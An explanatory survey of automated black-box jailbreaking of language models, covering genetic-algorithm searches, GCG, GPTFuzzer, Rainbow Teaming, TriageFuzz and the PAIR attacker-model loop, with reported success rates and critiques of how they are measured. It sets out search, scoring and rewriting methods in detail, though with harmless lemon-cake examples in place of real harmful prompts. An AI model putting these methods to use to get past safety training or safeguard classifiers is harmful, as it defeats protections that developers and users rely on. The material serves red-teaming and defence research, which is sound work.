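# Automated black-box jailbreaking: genetic algorithms, attacker language models and how they compare with human red-teaming

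## What is a black-box jailbreak, and how can the search for one be automated?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that makes a language model produce content its developer built it to refuse. It is a black-box jailbreak if the attacker finds it only by sending text to the model and reading the replies. People found the first ones by trial and error, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly automated the search. Some programs generate new prompts from the most successful earlier ones, and others use a second language model to rewrite a refused request until the first model answers it.

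A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then train it to decline certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and mark the worse one. A separate model learns from those comparisons to score any reply, and further training pushes the chat model towards replies that score well. For example, a developer might decide that a chatbot must never give out a recipe for lemon cake. The chatbot politely refuses a user who asks outright, and a jailbreak is any prompt that gets the recipe anyway.

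Many products add further layers of defence. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes developers who train a model to refuse and also pass its inputs and outputs through filters. A filter that is itself a trained model is called a safeguard classifier, and an attacker has to get past both it and the chat model.

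Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training leaves gaps, and later work still relies on them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much smaller range of languages, formats and styles than the text from which a model learns them, so the model may be able to interpret a request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second idea, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can still succeed in combination. If so, there are very many untested combinations to search, and a program can test more of them than a person can.

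Developers run such searches on their own models, as do outside evaluators. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies describes two years of this work by his team at the UK AI Security Institute with most of the leading laboratories, including tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which keep working through all the exchanges that a harmful project would need. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count red-teaming (the deliberate search for a system's failures) among the most widely used ways of probing generative AI. They add that its result is now often a number, the attack success rate, where it used to be a description of weaknesses. People seeking to misuse models could run the same programs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) concede this about their own algorithm in *The Attacker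 Moves Second*, though they report no case of it. They published the algorithm anyway, arguing that developers without strong tests will deploy defences that only look robust.

### Levels of access

How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues separate three settings.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's design, its weights and its internal states as it runs, and can therefore compute its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

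A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. In the more permissive version of this setting, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens, which are words or word fragments. Suppose one wording of the lemon-cake request gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.1 per cent, and another wording raises this to 2 per cent. Both will nearly always end in a refusal, but the second is twenty times more likely to get a compliant start, so an attacker who sees the probabilities knows to keep it.

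In the strictest setting, the attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does. Two wordings that both produce a refusal therefore look the same to the attacker. Seeing only the text causes most of the difficulty in black-box jailbreaking.

### Attacker, target and judge

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, state the problem compactly. An attacker, which in their case is itself a language model, writes a prompt *P*. The target model *T* receives it and returns a response *R*. A judge looks at both and gives a 1 if the response counts as a jailbreak and a 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another model. The task is then to

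find *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* ∼ *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*).

The last part means that the response is drawn at random. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it, and *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*) is the resulting distribution over whole responses. The same prompt can therefore succeed once and fail on the next try. Chouldechova and colleagues define the target to include the settings that also affect the response, namely the operator's standing instructions, the limit on reply length, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

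The judge also has to check the reply against what the attacker originally wanted. If someone asks the lemon-cake chatbot for a joke, it will comply, but the reply won't contain a recipe. Chao and colleagues therefore tie each search to a fixed objective. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack as a transformation that turns an original request into a new prompt, and they measure success against the original request. Some early judges made no such comparison. The one in Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues' *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted any reply as a success if it contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Better judges also make mistakes, so a search can return prompts that succeed only because the judge was wrong.

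Prompt injection is a related but distinct attack. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, whereas in a prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Nasr and colleagues test both attacks. The search methods are largely the same, but the harms and the criteria for success differ.

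### The four-step loop

Most automated attacks, on the account that Nasr and colleagues give, repeat four steps:

1. Propose: produce one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score: send them to the target and rate what comes back.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: change what the next round starts from, which may be the pool of prompts, the attacker model's instructions or its weights.

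The loop stops when the judge accepts a response or when the attacker has used up its query budget, the maximum number of prompts it may send. A first round against the lemon-cake chatbot might consist of eight rewordings. Six get a flat refusal, one gets a refusal followed by a remark about what makes a sponge rise, and one gets a list of ingredients without quantities. The attacker drops the first six and sends variations on the other two.

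Families of attack differ mainly in how they carry out the four steps. A gradient-based attack computes its proposals from the target model's internals. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines earlier prompts. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's weights towards whatever scored well. A person follows the same steps less systematically. Nasr and colleagues tried the loop on twelve published defences, adapting it to each, and got past all of them. They conclude that no defence should be called robust if any version of the loop adapted to it succeeds.

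Scoring is the hard step for a black-box attacker. The obvious score, the judge's yes-or-no verdict, gives every failed attempt a zero, so the search can't select near misses over worse failures. Nasr and colleagues observe that the search then becomes, in effect, random.

A graded score can reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a successful wording needs three separate features, and each new variation has a one-in-ten chance of supplying any given one. With a yes-or-no score, the attacker has to hit all three at once, which happens about once in 1,000 tries. If the score rises with each feature, the attacker can find one, keep it and look for the next, which takes about ten tries per feature, or thirty in total. Real prompts don't divide so neatly into separate features, but a graded score helps for the same reason.

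With text-only access, the attacker has to score each attempt from the target's reply. Nasr and colleagues pass the reply back to the model that writes the next candidates, and have a separate critic model score it from 1 to 10. They did not regard output probabilities as a useful substitute, so the middle level of access may help attackers less in practice than it would seem to.

Attacks published in 2026 also use carefully designed scores. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) rates each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, records whether it contains a refusal or a disclaimer, and uses all of this to rank candidates and guide the model that writes new ones. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues against a binary classifier because it gives no signal on requests the attack has not yet broken, so the attacker cannot build a partial success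 into a full one. The same paper says the score should be near zero for empty or garbled replies, since some defences work by making the model produce them. To save queries, *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) scores whether a reply engages with the request and how specific it is, and adds ratings that identify what the reply lacks.

The attack by Chao and colleagues shows that the graded signal does not have to be a number. Their judge returns only 0 or 1, but the attacker model also reads the failed response, and a written refusal usually contains some hint of what provoked it.

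### Early history

For a long time, finding a model's failures meant paying people to write test cases. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working at DeepMind, automated the writing. One language model generated questions, a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answered them, and a trained classifier flagged offensive answers. The method did not require access to the target's internals. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line prompt, drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7 per cent. These questions were not jailbreaks in the present sense, since most were innocuous and the chatbot's only safeguard was a hand-written prompt.

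When reinforcement learning rewarded the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, the rate of such replies rose above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The model kept repeating one kind of question that worked, and automated attacks have had this problem ever since.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead hired 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful, which gave the attacker two chances per turn and the developers labelled pairs for safety training. At the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The labour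 was cheap, at $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on the main platform, but about 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks.

Once ChatGPT was public, volunteers began searching for jailbreaks. Shen, Chen and colleagues' *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced hand-written jailbreaks through Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets from December 2022 on. One site, JailbreakChat, ran from early 2023 to 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), its users uploaded general-purpose prompts and voted them up or down according to whether they worked, and the site listed the most popular first. The users were in effect running the search loop by hand, with votes as the score.

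Then, in July 2023, came the attack against which later black-box methods measured themselves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, a white-box method. It leaves the request as it is and adds a suffix of 20 tokens, which it adjusts until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. For the lemon-cake chatbot, the wanted opening would be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". The quantity to minimise is

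*L* = −log *p*(wanted opening | request + suffix),

on the theory that a model which has started to comply will usually carry on. At each step the gradient picks out the 256 most promising replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. The program draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these, runs each through the model to measure *L* exactly, and keeps the best. It does this 500 times, and 500 times 512 comes to 256,000 queries for one request.

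This worked very well on the open models of the day. Searching separately for each request, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99 of 100 requests with Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests also worked on 84 of 100 new ones on the Llama model. More surprisingly, the prompts transferred, meaning that they worked on models other than the ones used to produce them. Suffixes built only on open models broke 86.6 per cent of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent on Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked. The effect on GPT-4 did not last. Chao and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4, with other requests and a different judge, and found that GCG prompts made on Vicuna transferred 4 per cent of the time.

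In the same comparison, a GCG run took 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of memory on a specialised graphics processor, while Chao and colleagues allowed their own black-box attack at most 90 queries per request. The two attacks' query counts are not directly comparable, because GCG sends its queries to a copy of the model on the attacker's own machine, where no provider can limit or block them. An attacker targeting a model behind a commercial interface has neither a copy nor a gradient. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They recommend methods that work directly on the text.

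## How does a genetic algorithm search for a jailbreak?

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, gives each a fitness score, and breeds the next population from those that scored well. The method suits problems where it is possible to compare solutions but not to calculate how to improve them. Black-box attackers face this kind of problem because they can compare a model's replies but have no access to its gradients.

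### One generation, step by step

Suppose a chatbot answers every question in plain prose, and someone wants a short string of words that, when added to any question, will make it answer in rhyme. The genetic algorithm starts with five strings of four random dictionary words. To score a string, it adds the string to ten ordinary questions, sends them to the chatbot, and calculates the share of sentences in the replies that rhyme with a neighbouring sentence.

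| First population | Fitness |
|---|---|
| answer song table moon | 0.45 |
| copper under bell tell | 0.40 |
| river verse nine green | 0.30 |
| ladder poem cloud seven | 0.25 |
| window stone slowly grey | 0.05 |

The program then selects parents, often through a tournament, in which it picks two strings at random and makes the fitter one a parent. Suppose "answer song table moon" beats "window stone slowly grey", and "copper under bell tell" beats "ladder poem cloud seven". The two winners become parents. Random pairing also gives middling strings a chance to become parents, which helps because a string with a poor score may still contain a useful word.

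Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the ends. A cut after the second word produces "answer song bell tell" and "copper under table moon". The first child combines a musical word from one parent with a rhyming pair from the other. The program has no way to identify the useful halves in advance, so it keeps both children and scores them.

Two more tournaments select the parents "river verse nine green" and "copper under bell tell", and crossover after the first word gives the children "river under bell tell" and "copper verse nine green". Mutation then replaces the occasional word at random, here changing "under" to "couplet" in one child. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but they can introduce words like "couplet", which none of the original five strings contained, whereas crossover can only rearrange words already in the population.

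Finally, the program copies the best of the old strings unchanged into the new population. This step, known as elitism, keeps them from being lost.

| Second population | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| answer song bell tell | crossover | 0.70 |
| river couplet bell tell | crossover and mutation | 0.55 |
| answer song table moon | copied unchanged | 0.45 |
| copper verse nine green | crossover | 0.30 |
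| copper under table moon | crossover | 0.05 |

The average score has risen from 0.29 to 0.41, and the best from 0.45 to 0.70. Scoring five strings on ten questions takes 50 queries, so a hundred generations would take 5,000. If none of the original strings had produced a single rhyme, every tournament would have been a tie and the program would have selected strings at random.

### Open Sesame

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) applied this scheme to jailbreaking almost unchanged in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*. They evolved strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, starting with tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The attack adds the string to the end of a request without changing the request itself. They wanted a universal string that would work with many requests, and believed theirs was the first automated black-box attack to produce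 one.

The result looks like a GCG suffix, but GCG's probability score is out of reach with text-only access. Lapid and colleagues therefore needed a score that they could compute from the reply. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their score compares the reply with a desired reply:

*L*(*x*<sub>user</sub> ‖ *x*<sub>adv</sub>) = −cos( *f*(LLM(*x*<sub>user</sub> ‖ *x*<sub>adv</sub>)), *f*(*y*<sub>target</sub>) )

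Here *x*<sub>user</sub> is the request, *x*<sub>adv</sub> is the added string, and ‖ joins the two. LLM(…) is the reply, *y*<sub>target</sub> is the desired reply, and *f* is the embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers. If these lists are treated as arrows, their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The minus sign turns the similarity into a loss, so the best candidate has the lowest average loss over a random sample of 50 requests.

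They split Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests into 70 per cent for the search and 30 per cent for testing, and repeated the experiment with a second random split. Each search ran for 100 generations. A population of 10 therefore required 100 × 10 × 50 = 50,000 queries to the target model, and populations of 20 and 30 required 100,000 and 150,000. That is a lot of queries, but the attacker can reuse the resulting string on any request. The larger populations brought no visible benefit. Averaged over all other settings, the success rate on Vicuna-7B was 94.8 per cent for populations of 10 and 94.7 per cent for populations of 30.

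The appendix gives results for 27 combinations of population size, string length and embedding model for each target. On the test requests, the evolved strings succeeded between 90.7 and 98.4 per cent of the time with Vicuna-7B, and between 95.5 and 99.7 per cent with Llama-2-7B-chat. Without an added string, the rates were 0.6 per cent for Vicuna and 16.3 per cent for Llama.

These figures depend heavily on what counted as success. Lapid and colleagues instructed the models to open with a set agreeable phrase if they knew the answer and with a set refusal if they did not. They counted an attack as successful if the reply opened with exactly the agreeable phrase and contained none of five stock refusals. The test did not cover whether the rest of the reply was useful to someone with bad intentions.

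The fitness score has the same weakness. In the lemon-cake example, the desired reply is "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". A response that repeats this sentence and then recommends a bakery will probably score well, because its wording and subject are nearly the same. A real recipe that starts by weighing the flour may score worse. A refusal that mentions lemon cake can also score higher than it should, because it shares the subject. One of the replies that Lapid and colleagues print to illustrate their attack answers a request about poisoning with advice on spraying crop pests.

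Their results also show Llama-2-7B-Chat as easier to jailbreak than Vicuna-7B, the reverse of the usual result. GCG, which has full access to the weights, had much more success with Vicuna-7B. It would be odd if a search without that access found Llama-2 easier. The instruction about opening phrases may explain some of the difference, and the two sets of rates probably don't measure the same thing.

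The evolved strings are a jumble of word fragments, symbols and several alphabets. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that another language model could detect them, as could a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, revised the method to address both problems. Their fitness score is the reply's similarity to the desired response minus its similarity to a standard refusal, so a refusal gains less by staying on topic. Any reply containing a stock refusal phrase scores −1. They also compared a version of the search that builds nonsense text from tokens in a model's vocabulary with one that picks common English words and has a language model work them into a readable sentence.

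Readable suffixes worked better than nonsense ones on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. Of 520 requests, 6.0 per cent counted as jailbroken with no suffix, 12.0 per cent with a nonsense suffix and 19.6 per cent with a readable one. Cutting the suffix short reduced its effect from 18.4 to 13.2 per cent. The other target, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 92.9 per cent of the requests without a suffix, and every suffix lowered that rate slightly.

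Even the best of these results on Llama is far below the 95 per cent and more reported in *Open Sesame*. The model is newer, the criterion is different, and the search used about 20,000 queries, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The requests used to guide the search came from the same 520 used to report the results, which if anything should have made the method look better.

### AutoDAN and the price of a better score

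Other researchers evolved whole readable prompts instead of suffixes. The best-known early example is *AutoDAN* (2023), which uses a hierarchical genetic algorithm. Sun and Karafili summarise how it works in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*. At the paragraph level, AutoDAN selects good prompts, recombines them and has a language model rephrase them. At the sentence level, it replaces individual words, guided by a running record of which words have appeared in high-scoring prompts.

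*AutoDAN* is not fully black-box, because its fitness function scores a prompt by the probability that the target would begin its reply with a given agreeable text, much as GCG does. It doesn't need gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities for words chosen by the attacker, which the model may never write. An ordinary chatbot user cannot get those probabilities, so Sun and Karafili class the method as white-box.

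The search gets a graded score even when every prompt in the population ends in a refusal, but this isn't always enough. The genetic algorithm did poorly on Llama 2 when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) was robust. *AutoDAN* compares the difficulty to a vanishing gradient, where the learning signal becomes too weak to learn from. Presumably the candidates' scores were too close together for selection to make much progress.

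Sun and Karafili tried to measure how much the extra access helps by comparing AutoDAN with two text-only methods of their own, a genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy that uses mutation but no crossover. With language-model rephrasing switched off for all the methods, each got at least one reply without a refusal phrase for at least 98.7 per cent of requests to Vicuna. On Llama-2 with its system prompt, the full hierarchical version of AutoDAN reached 61.3 per cent and its simpler version 37.9 per cent, while the evolution strategy reached 30.3 per cent and the genetic algorithm 23.5 per cent.

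So the probabilities seem to help most against the more resistant model, though the comparison has a flaw. The stated plan was to run every method on requests that AutoDAN can handle, but the scores for the text-only methods match, to three decimal places, those reported earlier for a different set. The text-only methods may therefore not have been tested on the same requests as the methods that use probabilities.

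### When a language model makes the mutations

Changing one word at random is a small step that usually doesn't help. If a program swaps a word in "please answer in verse" for a random one, the phrase will probably stop making sense. A language model asked to rephrase the same line might return "give your reply as a sea shanty", in which nearly every word is different but the request is readable and still has a good chance of producing rhyme. Rephrasing can therefore make larger changes with each query, and the resulting prompts no longer stand out as gibberish.

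Using a language model to mutate prompts is convenient, but it tends to steer the search toward the changes that model usually makes. Sun and Karafili avoid helper models partly because the results would then depend on the helper's abilities and biases. Most later work uses them despite this drawback, including the evolutionary attack of Nasr and colleagues.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential example. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method dating from 1990 in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers start from a stock of sample inputs, or seeds, and add any altered version that triggers new behaviour. In this case, the seeds are jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online, each with a blank for any request. *GPTFUZZER* condenses templates that had needed several exchanges into a single prompt,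 so that each trial takes only one query.

In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, has a language model rewrite it, inserts a request and sends the result to the target. If a trained judge model classifies the reply as a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it. Unlike in a textbook genetic algorithm, the pool can keep growing and each template simply passes or fails. This crude scoring is workable because the human-written seeds start the search near prompts that have succeeded before.

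Yu and colleagues give an example of why small changes can be enough. One hand-written template worked on an early-2023 version of ChatGPT but failed on an update released later that year. When they added some text to the beginning, it worked on both versions. The update had evidently blocked the original template but not close variants of it.

The choice of which template to alter matters more as the pool grows. One rule that they considered, borrowed from the mathematics of slot machines, gives each template the score

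*r̄* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is its average reward so far, *N* is the total number of rounds, *n* is how often the program has picked it, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is larger for neglected templates. Take *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5. A template picked 40 times with an average reward of 0.5 scores about 0.74. One picked only 4 times, with an average reward of 0.25, scores about 0.93, so the program tries the less proven template next.

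Yu and colleagues found that this rule was often more efficient than choosing at random or in rotation, but it could still keep choosing descendants of one early success. To vary the choices more, they replaced it with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

They reported success rates above 90 per cent against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when every initial template had failed. The templates also worked on models that the search had never queried, with success rates of 61 per cent on Bard, 90 per cent on Claude 2 and 95 per cent on PaLM 2. All of these models are now outdated.

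GPTFuzzer did less well in a later test. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method 25 queries per request and counted the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, as judged by a trained classifier. GPTFuzzer reached 52 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but 5 per cent on GPT-4o and 3 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among open models, it reached 74 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 3 per cent on Llama-3-8B. These low figures don't refute the original ones, because GPTFuzzer has to find out which seeds work and is bound to do worse with so few queries. But its success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the target model and the number of queries.

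### Rainbow Teaming and the search for variety

A search that rewards only success tends to fill up with near-copies of whatever worked first. The question-writing model of Perez and colleagues had the same problem and kept using the word "invisible". This may not matter to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know where a model is weak or needs varied examples for safety training.

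*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ in specified ways. It follows the MAP-Elites algorithm and stores candidate prompts in a grid. If *d*(*x*) is the cell a prompt *x* belongs to and *f*(*x*) is its quality, the aim is to find, for every cell *z*, the prompt with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*. A prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so even a very good one cannot replace prompts in other cells.

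For the rhyming chatbot, the rows of the grid might be subjects and the columns verse forms. In the main experiments, the rows were ten categories of risk and the columns ten styles of attack, giving 100 cells. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random, say one that produces sonnets about cooking.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, say limericks about gardening, with a preference for cells whose present occupants are weak.
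3. A language model rewrites the prompt once for each feature, here first for the subject and then for the form. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares that answer with the one drawn by the destination cell's present occupant. The better prompt gets the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each out of ten, for two reasons. First, language models agree with people more often when they compare answers than when they grade a single one, which matters because the search will exploit any quirk in the grading. Second, once a prompt scores ten out of ten, the program can't recognise a better one. To reduce the judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first, they swap the order of the answers and take a majority vote.

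After 2,000 iterations, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies, as judged by GPT-4, from Llama 2-chat 7B and from Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98 per cent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and 90 per cent or more for larger versions of Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters.

These percentages are the share of cells that ended up with a working prompt. With 2,000 iterations and 100 cells, each cell had about 20 attempts on average, so any one attempt may be much less likely to work. The six-point gap between the models is weak evidence of a real difference, because on a sample of 100 prompts and replies, human raters agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 81 per cent.

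Two control experiments help explain why the method works. One generated every prompt from scratch instead of altering stored ones, and the other altered prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method. An idea that succeeds in one category often seems to need only a modest change to succeed in another, and a separate search for each request would not benefit from this.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the method on 100 specific harmful requests from a public benchmark. It found more jailbreaks than two versions of Chao and colleagues' attack, and found them for more of the requests. A prompt counted as a jailbreak if any of four replies to it was harmful. Models trained on the prompts that the search had found became harder to attack, including by a new run of the same search, and kept their general abilities.

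*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original design for storing only one prompt per cell and for relying on pairwise comparisons, which are slow and make little use of fitness scores to steer the search. The complaint about speed is fair, but numerical scores bring back the problem of the fixed scale. Which method is better probably depends on whether a run is long enough for many prompts to reach the top score.

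### Evolutionary attacks in 2026

Recent methods still use mutation and selection, but they differ in what they evolve and where they get the score.

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves small computer programs instead of prompts. Each candidate is a pair of rules, one for scrambling a request and one for restoring it, and the attack gives the target the scrambled text and the means to decode it. The scrambling exploits mismatched generalization. A second language model writes the mutations and crossovers. It is given information on whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents, and it can try several times to repair a pair of rules that fails to restore the original request.

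The search aims for both a high success rate and fluent replies, which can conflict. It therefore keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures, a set called the Pareto front. Fluency is a doubtful measure of harm, since a polite refusal is also fluent, and the search uses it only alongside a judge model's assessment of success.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-nano, using six sets of harmful requests for each. They compared it with six existing attacks by hypervolume, a single number that is higher when an attack does well on both aims. Their method came first in 15 of the 18 cases. It lost the other three to CodeAttack, a fixed, hand-designed method, all on GPT-4.1-nano, the only commercial model tested. On requests not used in the search, CodeAttack was ahead in both GPT-4.1-nano comparisons. The evolved rules were more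 consistent across models, but they had no clear advantage over CodeAttack on GPT-4.1-nano.

Chen and colleagues designed their program, TriageFuzz, to use fewer queries. It gets its score from a different, open model whose internals the attacker can inspect. This surrogate model estimates which parts of a prompt are most likely to provoke a refusal, and a language model rewrites only those parts. If no rewrite succeeds, the surrogate also estimates how likely each one is to be refused, and the program allots more of the next batch of mutations to those with lower scores. A prompt with refusal score *s* gets a share proportional to exp(−*s*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how strongly the program favours low-scoring prompts. With *τ* = 0.3 and ten mutations to distribute, prompts scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get one, two and seven.

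The stand-in's estimates make up for the lack of information in a refusal without using any queries. This works only if models tend to refuse the same things. Chen and colleagues found rank correlations often close to 0.90 between different models' refusal scores. However, their sample mixed harmful requests with innocent ones, so any two models that could tell these apart would have agreed considerably.

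The attack results are better evidence. Within 25 queries, TriageFuzz succeeded on 94 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 84 per cent to GPT-4o and 80.5 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On six open models, the rates were 88 to 96 per cent. Changing the stand-in model typically changed the rates by only two to four percentage points. The method needs only black-box access to its target, but the attacker also needs an open model and the hardware to run it.

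The newest target in any of these experiments is an August 2025 version of GPT-5, which Sun and Karafili used only to test transfer. They evolved prompts on small open models for at most eight generations, with populations of 10 or 14, and sent the successful ones to GPT-5 unchanged. Prompts evolved on Llama-2 with its system prompt avoided a refusal 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25.4 per cent for prompts evolved on Vicuna. Sun and Karafili suggest that attacks that defeat a stricter model generalise better.

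A simpler explanation for the higher transfer rate from Llama-2 may be that it had already filtered out the requests that GPT-5 would also refuse. Only prompts that had worked on the original model went on to GPT-5. Llama-2 supplied about 135 prompts, or 23.5 per cent of the 574 requests, while Vicuna supplied all 574. The transfer rates therefore correspond to about 113 prompts from Llama-2 and 146 from Vicuna that worked on GPT-5.

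The test also used a lenient criterion, counting a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By that standard, Llama-2 without its system prompt was jailbroken on 65.3 per cent of the requests even without an attack. The tests also cut GPT-5's replies off at 128 tokens and set its reasoning effort to the minimum, so the 83.7 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often an evolved prompt would get a complete harmful answer from GPT-5 in normal use.

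## How does a second language model rewrite a refused request?

An attacker model takes the target's refusal as input, generates a possible explanation for it, and writes the next prompt accordingly. Many later attacks build on a version of this method by Chao and colleagues from October 2023, called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). In most evolutionary attacks, by contrast, the language model only rephrases or combines prompts that a selection rule has picked, and it usually doesn't receive the target's refusals.

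### One stream of PAIR

The attacker model starts with a system prompt that states the objective, sets the format of its answers and includes some examples. It then works through a loop:

1. The attacker writes a prompt *P*, along with a short assessment of how to improve on its earlier attempts.
2. The target receives *P* and nothing else, and returns a response *R*.
3. The judge looks at both and gives a score *S* of 1 or 0.
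4. If *S* is 1, the program stops and returns *P*. Otherwise it adds *P*, *R* and *S* to the conversation history *C*, which the attacker reads before writing its next prompt.

In symbols, one pass is

*P* ∼ *q*<sub>A</sub>(*C*), *R* ∼ *q*<sub>T</sub>(*P*), *C* ← *C* + [*P*, *R*, *S*],

where *q*<sub>A</sub> is the attacker's counterpart of the target's distribution *q*<sub>T</sub>. The attacker's output depends on the whole history, while the target's depends only on the latest prompt. A run of failed attempts therefore can't make the target more cautious, because it meets each prompt as the start of a new conversation. The attacker can't build on a partial concession within a conversation either. Whatever finally works has to fit into a single prompt, which also makes it easy to try on other models.

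Suppose the objective is the lemon-cake recipe. The attacker's first prompt might be a request for a short story about a baker. The chatbot writes the story but leaves out the recipe, so the judge gives a 0. The attacker might then write in its assessment that the story request avoided a refusal but produced no quantities, and its next prompt might be a request for a scene in which the baker reads out a shopping list.

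Writing the assessment before the prompt is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model sets out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Chao and colleagues also divide the work among three versions of the attacker's system prompt, which emphasise role-playing, logical argument and appeals to authority respectively.

### Breadth against depth

PAIR runs several copies of the loop at once, each called a stream. With *N* streams of at most *K* steps each, it sends the target at most *N* × *K* queries. The standard setting is 30 streams of 3 steps, or 90 queries per request.

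With so many streams, the attack can often succeed even if each stream rarely does. If every stream has a 5 per cent chance and the streams are independent, all thirty fail with probability 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.21, so at least one succeeds about 79 per cent of the time.

The same 90 queries could instead run nine streams of ten steps. Which is better depends on how much the later steps add. Suppose the first three steps give a stream its 5 per cent chance of success, and each further step adds half a percentage point. A ten-step stream then succeeds 8.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of the nine succeeds about 55 per cent of the time. Each long stream would need a success rate of about 16 per cent to match the thirty short ones.

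Chao and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model, to attack Vicuna in streams of up to twelve steps. Jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and further steps helped less and less. Beyond 50 steps, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. We should expect some decline however well the attacker learns, because the search stops when a request succeeds and only the harder requests reach the later steps. Even so, the results favour many short streams over a few long ones.

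### What PAIR achieved

The main test used JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 requests split evenly across ten categories. Mixtral was again the attacker. The judge was Llama Guard, an open safeguard classifier chosen from six candidates.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
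| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
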